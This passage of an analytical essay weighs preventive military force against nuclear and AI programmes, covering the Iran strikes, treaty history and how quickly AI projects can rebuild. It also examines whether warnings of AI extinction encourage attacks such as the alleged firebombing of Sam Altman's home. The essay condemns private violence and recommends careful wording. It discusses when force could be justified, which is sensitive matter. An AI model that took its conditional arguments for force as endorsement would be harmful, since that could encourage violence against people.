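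The uranium that Iran had already enriched probably survived, however. The IAEA later estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60 per cent just before the attacks, according to Israel National News. Weapons normally use uranium enriched to about 90 per cent, and most of the enrichment work is done by the time it reaches 60. Since the attacks, inspectors have been unable to confirm where the stockpile is. In February 2026 they used satellite pictures to observe regular activity at the bombed sites but couldn't explain it (Bloomberg Government's *Iran Seen Carrying Out Activity at Bombed Nuclear Sites* (2026)). In a letter that month, quoted in The Journal's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended*, Iran told the agency that threats and attacks had made normal inspections "legally untenable and materially impracticable".

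A second and much longer war began on 28 February 2026. Reuters' *First IAEA report on Iran’s nuclear programme since February shows little change* (2026) reported that, after three months, the IAEA had made no major changes to its assessment. Inspectors couldn't visit the sites to see the damage, so this is only weak evidence that the war failed. In August, ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) reported that key sites were badly damaged, but that Iran might still have enough uranium, if processed further, for up to ten nuclear bombs.

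By November the IAEA was increasingly concerned about the Isfahan plant, and didn't know exactly where it was or whether it held nuclear material (The National, *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant*, 2026). Iran said it was firmly committed to resuming inspections, but that talks about monitoring couldn't proceed under threat of attack (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed*, 2026). The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026).

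Both sides may be sincere. Inspectors need access to learn whether more force is necessary, and a government that expects more force has a reason to refuse them access, much as the Soviets did in 1946. The strikes have probably delayed an Iranian bomb, but they have also made it much harder to tell how long the delay will last.

### What treaties and controls achieved

The LessWrong post *you need to know about the baruch plan* observes that the IAEA, founded in 1957, was far weaker than the authority Baruch had wanted. Even so, nuclear weapons spread much more slowly than people had feared. In 1963 President Kennedy worried that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, but nine have them today. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them, and Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up the weapons they inherited from the Soviet Union.

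Treaties are only part of the reason so few countries have nuclear weapons, because many never wanted them. Export controls also failed to stop Pakistan, which built its programme with centrifuge designs taken from the Netherlands and parts bought from European companies. But controls can delay a programme by years, and they don't give the target the same reason to hide it as an air strike does.

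Threats of force played a part in some successes and very little part in others. The United States persuaded South Korea and Taiwan to abandon work on nuclear weapons by threatening to withdraw support, which is coercion but not a threat to attack. Its promise to defend them, which rested on American military power, also made a bomb less necessary. Iraq disarmed after losing a war. Libya gave up its programme in 2003, a few months after the invasion of Iraq, but it had been negotiating for years to escape sanctions. The United States considered bombing North Korea's reactor in 1994 but instead made a deal that froze plutonium production for eight years, and North Korea tested a bomb in 2006.

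Iran offers the most direct comparison. Under a 2015 agreement, it got rid of about 98 per cent of its enriched uranium and accepted close inspection in return for relief from sanctions. Israeli threats may have encouraged both sides to settle, but they reached the agreement without any bombing. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran began enriching to 60 per cent in 2021. Agreements can fail too, but while this one lasted, outsiders knew much more about the programme than they do now.

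Using force against a state that has disarmed can also make other states less willing to disarm. In 2011 NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow Muammar Gaddafi, who had given up Libya's nuclear weapons programme, and North Korea has cited his fate as a reason to keep its nuclear weapons. A government considering an AI agreement would want some assurance that disarming wouldn't make it easier to attack.

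### How AI projects differ

Zaidi and Dafoe warn that nuclear weapons are a poor analogy for AI in several ways. The table adapts their comparison for preventive strikes, with some additions.

| | Nuclear programmes | AI projects |
|---|---|---|
| **Visibility** | Tests are obvious, and inspectors can measure uranium and plutonium | Large data centres are easy to see, but what they are computing is not |
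| **Rebuilding** | Can take many years without foreign help | Can take months if chips are available, and copies of software may survive |
| **Civilian use** | Power and medicine, at a limited number of sites | Businesses and public services in most of the economy |
| **Cost of delay** | Mostly falls on the country that wanted a bomb | May also postpone medical and economic benefits for everyone |

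An attacker could find a large data centre more easily than a hidden centrifuge plant, but would find it harder to tell whether it was dangerous, because the same chips can train a superintelligence or answer customers' questions. Zaidi and Dafoe think nuclear developments are easier to verify from outside than AI developments, and that governments could control the nuclear supply chain without disrupting much of industry.

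In March 2026, during the conflict with Iran, drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a nearby strike damaged another in Bahrain. Amazon reported structural damage, power loss and water damage from firefighting, and advised customers to move their work to other regions. The attacks were not meant to stop superintelligence, so they are poor evidence about how a government would react to losing an AI project. They do illustrate two of the difficulties in the table, because the damage disrupted ordinary businesses and customers could move their computing elsewhere.

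The greatest difficulty for preventive force may be that the target can rebuild. In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI said that it had set up a data centre with 100,000 advanced chips in 122 days. Better methods can also make up for lost hardware. Scher and colleagues' figure suggests that the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a country that lost half its AI chips could recover its old position in under eight months without replacing any, and one that lost 90 per cent could do so in about two years. Recovery would take longer if researchers needed the lost chips to find the better methods, and less time if the country could buy new chips.

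A two-year delay could be very valuable if governments used it to agree on a ban or if safety researchers were close to a solution, but it would be worth little if the country that lost its chips spent the time moving its project underground. Strikes would be most effective against a country that, like Syria, couldn't easily replace what it lost. But such a country would depend on foreign chips, so export controls might stop it without an attack. The United States and China are the countries most likely to build superintelligence, and both have the engineers to start again and nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

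Coexistence might also be harder with AI than it was with nuclear weapons. Zaidi and Dafoe argue that extra bombs add little once a country can reliably retaliate after an attack, while AI has no obvious point beyond which progress stops being useful. The United States and the Soviet Union could each feel fairly safe with an equally strong rival, but a government will find it much harder to feel safe if it expects its rival's AI to keep improving until it can overcome any defence. Russell's mistake about the Soviet Union is therefore only limited evidence that waiting would be safe this time.

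## Whether arguing for conditional force leads people to attack

Critics say that if enough people hear that AI may kill everyone, or that force would be justified under some condition, one of them will eventually attack someone. Some call such speech "stochastic terrorism", meaning that it makes attacks more likely across a large audience even though nobody can predict who will attack. When Bertrand Russell argued for an atomic ultimatum, his listeners couldn't issue one themselves. Someone who reads today that AI may kill everyone can't order an air strike either, but could attack the head of an AI company.

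Abrams (2026), who studies extremism at George Washington University, makes a moderate version of the charge in *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence*. Abrams argues that people who think the end is near will take bigger risks and are more willing to support or commit extreme acts against whatever threatens them. RealClearMarkets' *From Discord to Molotov Cocktails* (2026) similarly argues that talk about AI safety can encourage extremist thinking once it loses nuance.

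A related challenge usually comes from people who don't believe in the danger. They say that anyone who really expected AI to kill everyone would already be violent, so those who claim to expect it must be insincere or dangerous.

### The attacks and threats

Prosecutors say that in April 2026 a 20-year-old man from Texas threw a Molotov cocktail over a fence at Sam Altman's home and threatened to burn down OpenAI's headquarters and kill everyone inside. He faces local and federal charges and has pleaded not guilty to attempted murder. ABC7 San Francisco reported that at a hearing on 8 July, a judge scheduled his preliminary hearing for 19 August, and his lawyer said he had been suffering from acute psychosis at the time of the attack. Police had been trying to identify a woman who phoned his hotel two days before the attack and might have helped him (Maxwell (2026), in *Police Search For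 Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*).

Four days before that attack, somebody fired 13 rounds into the home of an Indianapolis councillor who had supported a data centre, and left a note opposing data centres. *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats* (Gliha and Freeman, 2026) reports that other local officials have received threats and that police have arrested residents at public meetings. The arrests are weak evidence of violence, since police can arrest someone at a meeting just for refusing to stop talking.

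Abrams also cites the Zizians, a cult-like group linked to six deaths, whose leader came to see AI as a threat to humanity. This case fits the charge less well because none of the dead was building AI. They were a landlord, a married couple, a Border Patrol agent and two of the group's own associates.

In November 2025, OpenAI told employees to stay inside its San Francisco offices after an alleged threat from a former member of the protest group Stop AI, but no attack followed.

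### What the extremism researchers blame

Fear of extinction seems to explain only part of this record. The Counter Extremism Project's *Anti-Tech Extremism and the Data Center Challenge* says that opposition to AI also comes from worries about jobs, energy, water and surveillance, and that the two April attacks are not enough to establish that there is a unified movement. Tech Policy Press' *To Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence, Strengthen Democracy* blames the violence on the building of AI infrastructure, the blurring line between tech and government elites, and fear of AI's social consequences.

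The Soufan Center (2025), a security research group, found that calls to destroy data centres before they destroyed people's livelihoods were among the most common themes in what people said about the centres. It thought that people's beliefs about how AI affects jobs might matter more than the actual effects. The Soufan Center (2026) found some of the most threatening language in disputes over local planning decisions. Most of it was about the data centres, though officials were often the targets of vitriolic campaigns. People who write such things may never have heard of superintelligence.

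Hostility to technology is also much older than the present fear of AI, and Lubrano (2026) notes in *A Silent Escalation* that anti-technology violence has existed for decades. Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, killed three people with bombs between 1978 and 1995 because he thought people could not control industrial society and were badly suited to living in it. He wanted to bring down the whole system, whereas people who fear extinction from AI mostly want to stop only AI.

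In *Anti-Technology Narratives That May Lead to Violence Spread Online* (Global Network on Extremism and Technology, 2026), Abrams distinguishes people whose only aim is to destroy a technology from extremists who add hostility to technology to some other cause. Abrams thinks social media can draw people into either kind of violence, and cites a study that found "a robust association between technological fear and support for political violence" among American adults.

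That association is some evidence for the charge, but it doesn't show that fear causes support for violence. People who distrust every institution might both fear technology and approve of violence. Saying in a survey that violence is acceptable is also very different from committing it, and "technological fear" can include much more than fear of extinction.

*Beyond Misuse* (Veilleux-Lepage, 2026) argues that researchers have concentrated on how terrorists might use AI and neglected the grievances that AI itself creates. Because AI affects all of society, it may produce the conditions that have led to political violence in the past, as well as attackers who fit no familiar ideology. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, took up the same problem in October. *Will AI Concerns Become a New Source of Terrorism?* (McCabe, 2026) examines the record of anti-AI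 violence and the history of how new terrorist causes emerge.

Personal crisis is another explanation, and it is compatible with the others. If the man accused of attacking Altman's home was psychotic, his illness may explain why he acted, while public talk about AI explains whom he chose. Abrams reports that before the attack, the accused man told podcast reporters he believed AI would probably end the human race. Without such talk, he might have attacked nobody, or he might have fixated on something else and attacked a different person. The charge against the talk is much more serious in the first case, because the talk would have led to an additional attack rather than changed the target of one. A single case isn't enough to tell which is right.

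### The industry's part

Company leaders have issued many of the warnings themselves, so if words did inspire the attack, some of them came from the industry. Abrams quotes Altman telling senators that if AI goes wrong, "it can go quite wrong", and Elon Musk calling AI a fundamental risk to civilisation's existence. According to RealClearMarkets, a document attributed to the accused man cites predictions by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, including his estimate of a 25 per cent chance that things go very badly.

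The industry may also contribute by telling people they have no choice. *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say* (Combs, 2026) reports the view that describing AI as inevitable and disruptive can make people desperate. This is plausible because the instrumental case for violence depends on two beliefs that people can easily pick up separately. Warnings about extinction encourage the belief that the stakes are enormous, and talk of inevitability encourages the belief that nothing gentler would work.

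If nothing can stop AI, violence can't stop it either, but a desperate person told this may conclude only that voting and protesting are useless. Campaigners for a ban can give the same impression when they say that governments will never listen. One reader of Yudkowsky's April essay asked, "And when the Law refuses to act? What then?"

### Whether believers ought to be violent already

Yudkowsky thinks people who challenge believers often argue badly about the danger itself. They infer that the belief must be false because it could be used to justify violence. But a comet could be heading for Earth even if the news would make some people violent.

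The challenge also assumes that violence would help. Yudkowsky asks his opponents whether they would conclude that superintelligence was never going to happen if they read tomorrow that he had been arrested for attacking an AI company's headquarters. He says he gets blank stares. In 1945 many people expected nuclear weapons to spread until somebody used them and their own families burned. They didn't attack the owners of uranium mines to prove they believed this, because doing so would not have changed countries' reasons for building bombs.

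Ordinary behaviour is also evidence against the challenge. Abrams cites a 2022 poll in which nearly 40 per cent of Americans said they were living in the end times. Almost none of these roughly 100 million adults attack anyone over it. The comparison is imperfect because Christians who expect the Second Coming don't usually think anyone should prevent it, while people who fear AI do want to prevent the disaster. Still, expecting the end of the world is a very weak predictor of violence.

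Abrams also compares talk of AI doom with the propaganda of Islamic State and of white supremacist "accelerationists", who use violence to hasten the collapse of society. (They are unrelated to the accelerationists who want faster AI progress.) Both movements excuse violence by saying the end is near. But their propagandists tell followers to kill people, whereas the best-known people warning about AI tell their followers not to. The comparison shows that apocalyptic messages are useful to violent movements, but not whether such a message makes people violent when it comes with a plea for peace.

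Some of Yudkowsky's readers thought an attacker might want to prove that the fear is sincere. One compared this with a hunger strike, in which people endanger themselves to show that they are serious. An attack, however, endangers other people. It might also show conviction, but another reader pointed out that it can equally suggest that the attacker is insane and that everyone who shares the fear is dangerous.

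### Taunts

Before and after the attack on Altman's home, some accelerationists on social media taunted people who fear extinction from AI for not turning to violence. Yudkowsky tells young readers to infer that these accelerationists expect an attack to help their own side, since they would be frightened, not amused, if they thought violence could stop AI from advancing.

This is good advice, but the inference is a little hasty. Someone who writes "if you really believed this, you'd do something" may only want to expose a hypocrite, without expecting anyone to act or having thought about who would benefit. Yudkowsky allows that these were "bad apples and not a bad barrel", because other accelerationists objected.

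Yudkowsky has a better point about how the public should assign blame. It makes sense to hold an attack against the movement it was meant to help, even if the movement's leaders condemn it, because otherwise leaders could send assassins and then disown them. But if the public blames the movement for every attack, the movement's opponents gain by provoking one. He compares this with police who dislike a march, let looters join it and then stop the marchers from driving the looters away. The public can avoid both problems by judging leaders on what they did beforehand, such as whether they discouraged violence and reported people who seemed likely to commit it. It can also blame people who tried to provoke an attack.

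### Speech and one person's reaction

Yudkowsky argues that society should not let one madman's possible reaction decide what everyone else may say. In his view, movement leaders should ask their people to behave, but mental illness is so common that nobody can expect them to succeed every time.

Some arithmetic supports him. If a warning reaches 200 million people and each has a one in 100 million chance of being moved to attack somebody, there will be two attacks on average, and the chance of at least one is about 86 per cent. So even a message that moves almost nobody to violence will probably be followed by some if the audience is large enough, and the violence alone is poor evidence that the message was reckless. The same would be true of warnings about abortion, immigration or climate change.

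But two attacks still matter. If a speaker could halve the number by choosing clearer words and still persuade as many legislators, there would be little excuse for the looser version. Yudkowsky is right that people shouldn't have to stay silent, but his reply doesn't answer the part of the charge about careless wording.

The value of the speech matters too. Yudkowsky points to Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which by April had found critical security flaws in every major operating system and browser. He thinks that the more power AI gives its owners, the more important it is for people to be free to criticise them. Abrams agrees that companies should be open about risks, but wants them to avoid "doomerism" and base what they say on "facts and not fear". That advice is easy to follow for someone who thinks the risk is small. It is much less clear how to follow it for a scientist who concludes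 from the evidence that the chance of extinction is 50 per cent, because that estimate will frighten people however calmly the scientist states it.

The US Supreme Court held in *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969) that the government may punish people for advocating force only if they intend to incite imminent lawless action and are likely to succeed. An article about how states should enforce a treaty falls far short of that standard. But even when the law protects an article, a writer who can foresee a misreading has some moral duty to prevent it.

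Governments could also increase the danger by treating critics of AI as a security problem. Police have begun to monitor local opposition to data centres, according to Tech Policy Press. Mauro Lubrano, who wrote *A Silent Escalation*, fears that officials will repeat mistakes they made with other kinds of extremism, and told reporters that "we're not off to a great start" (AlterNet). Spying on peaceful protesters could convince some of them that lawful protest is pointless, which is one of the two beliefs a person needs to become violent.

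### What the activist groups did

The two best-known protest groups both reject violence but differ over breaking the law. Pause AI, which campaigns for an international pause, organises legal demonstrations. Stop AI practises civil disobedience. Its members break laws openly and peacefully, for example by blocking the doors of OpenAI's offices, and accept the penalty.

In November 2025, Stop AI enforced its rule against violence on a member, the man alleged to have threatened OpenAI. The group said he had assaulted a colleague who refused him access to its money, and had made statements renouncing nonviolence. The colleague feared that the man might get a weapon and use it against people at AI companies. Stop AI expelled him and told the police, and when he disappeared, it warned the companies and the public.

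Critics can fairly say that a movement convinced of imminent extinction attracted someone who frightened even its own members. But those members knew their rule, noticed that he had rejected it and reported him. A group with no clear rule might have argued about whether he had a point. One of Yudkowsky's readers had also heard that the man later accused of attacking Altman's home was open with both groups about his interest in violence, and that both rejected it. If so, their rules kept him out but did not change his mind, and the groups could not supervise him after turning him away.

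The argument within the movement is now mostly about peaceful disruption. On 2 December 2026, Elliot Callender, 22, was on the tenth day of a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters. *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026) describes a gap between how urgent AI safety advocates think the danger is and how willing they are to take drastic measures. Many of these advocates are reluctant even to block a doorway, which suggests that believing AI threatens extinction does not easily lead to violence.

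Civil disobedience could make violence more or less likely. It gives frightened people something to do that is more dramatic than writing to a legislator, and it puts them among others who have promised not to hurt anyone. But it could also get them used to breaking the law, and leave them more frustrated if the companies ignore them. The man Stop AI expelled may be an example of this, but one person is too little evidence to tell which effect is stronger. Organisers can make violence less likely by first training people in nonviolence and agreeing on what they will not do.

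### Whether "it wouldn't work" is condemnation enough

Yudkowsky's April essay condemns private violence mainly by arguing that it would fail. Some people took this to mean that terrorism would be worthwhile if it were practical. Yudkowsky denied saying so and pointed them to his 2008 essay on why ends don't justify means among humans.

The denial is accurate, but the complaint is reasonable. "Violence is wrong because it fails" is very close to a conditional endorsement, since it leaves open what would follow if violence succeeded. It gives no reason to hold back to someone who thinks they have found the one attack that would work. Another reader also noticed that "individual violence never helps" is a stronger claim than "it helps less than peaceful work", and a would-be attacker who can think of one exception may dismiss the whole argument.

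Other people in AI safety replied that trying to murder Altman is evil for the same reasons murder usually is, but that saying so won't persuade anyone contemplating it. They may be right about someone who has already decided that morality permits the attack. But most readers have not, and a long essay on whether violence works can give them the impression that the morality of murder is an open question. Readers need both arguments, and the moral one should come first. Yudkowsky's essay does at least end by including "Sam Altman too" among the people he wants to save.

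### Careful wording

A careful speaker would say who may use force, under what condition and on whose judgement, and that no one else may use it. The examples in the table are invented.

| Loose wording | What it leaves open | More careful wording |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody has to stop these companies. | Who should act | Governments should stop them, by law and by treaty. |
| Force would be justified if AI became too dangerous. | Who decides, and what counts as too dangerous | Treaty members could use force if inspectors confirmed that a state was training above the agreed limit and it refused to stop. |
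| Violence would only hurt our cause. | Whether it would be right if it helped | Attacking people is wrong, and it would also hurt our cause. |
| Nothing can stop this now. | Whether peaceful work has any point | We may well fail, but a treaty would improve our chances. |
| These people are murdering your children. | Whether to treat engineers as attackers | Their work could kill everyone, including their own children. |

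None of this requires understating the danger. A person who thinks extinction is 90 per cent likely can say so, and then say what governments should do about it. Using softer language to hide the force in a proposed treaty would not help either, because readers who sense evasion will fill in the details themselves.

Careful wording also has limits. A person in acute psychosis may ignore every qualification, and most people will encounter the argument in a short quotation or someone else's summary. Speakers should therefore put the qualification in the same sentence as the call for force, where it is harder to cut. Even that can fail, as it did when critics shortened the proposal Yudkowsky made in *Time*. Someone who reads only their version will learn that a well-known researcher wants data centres bombed, but not that he wants only states to do it.
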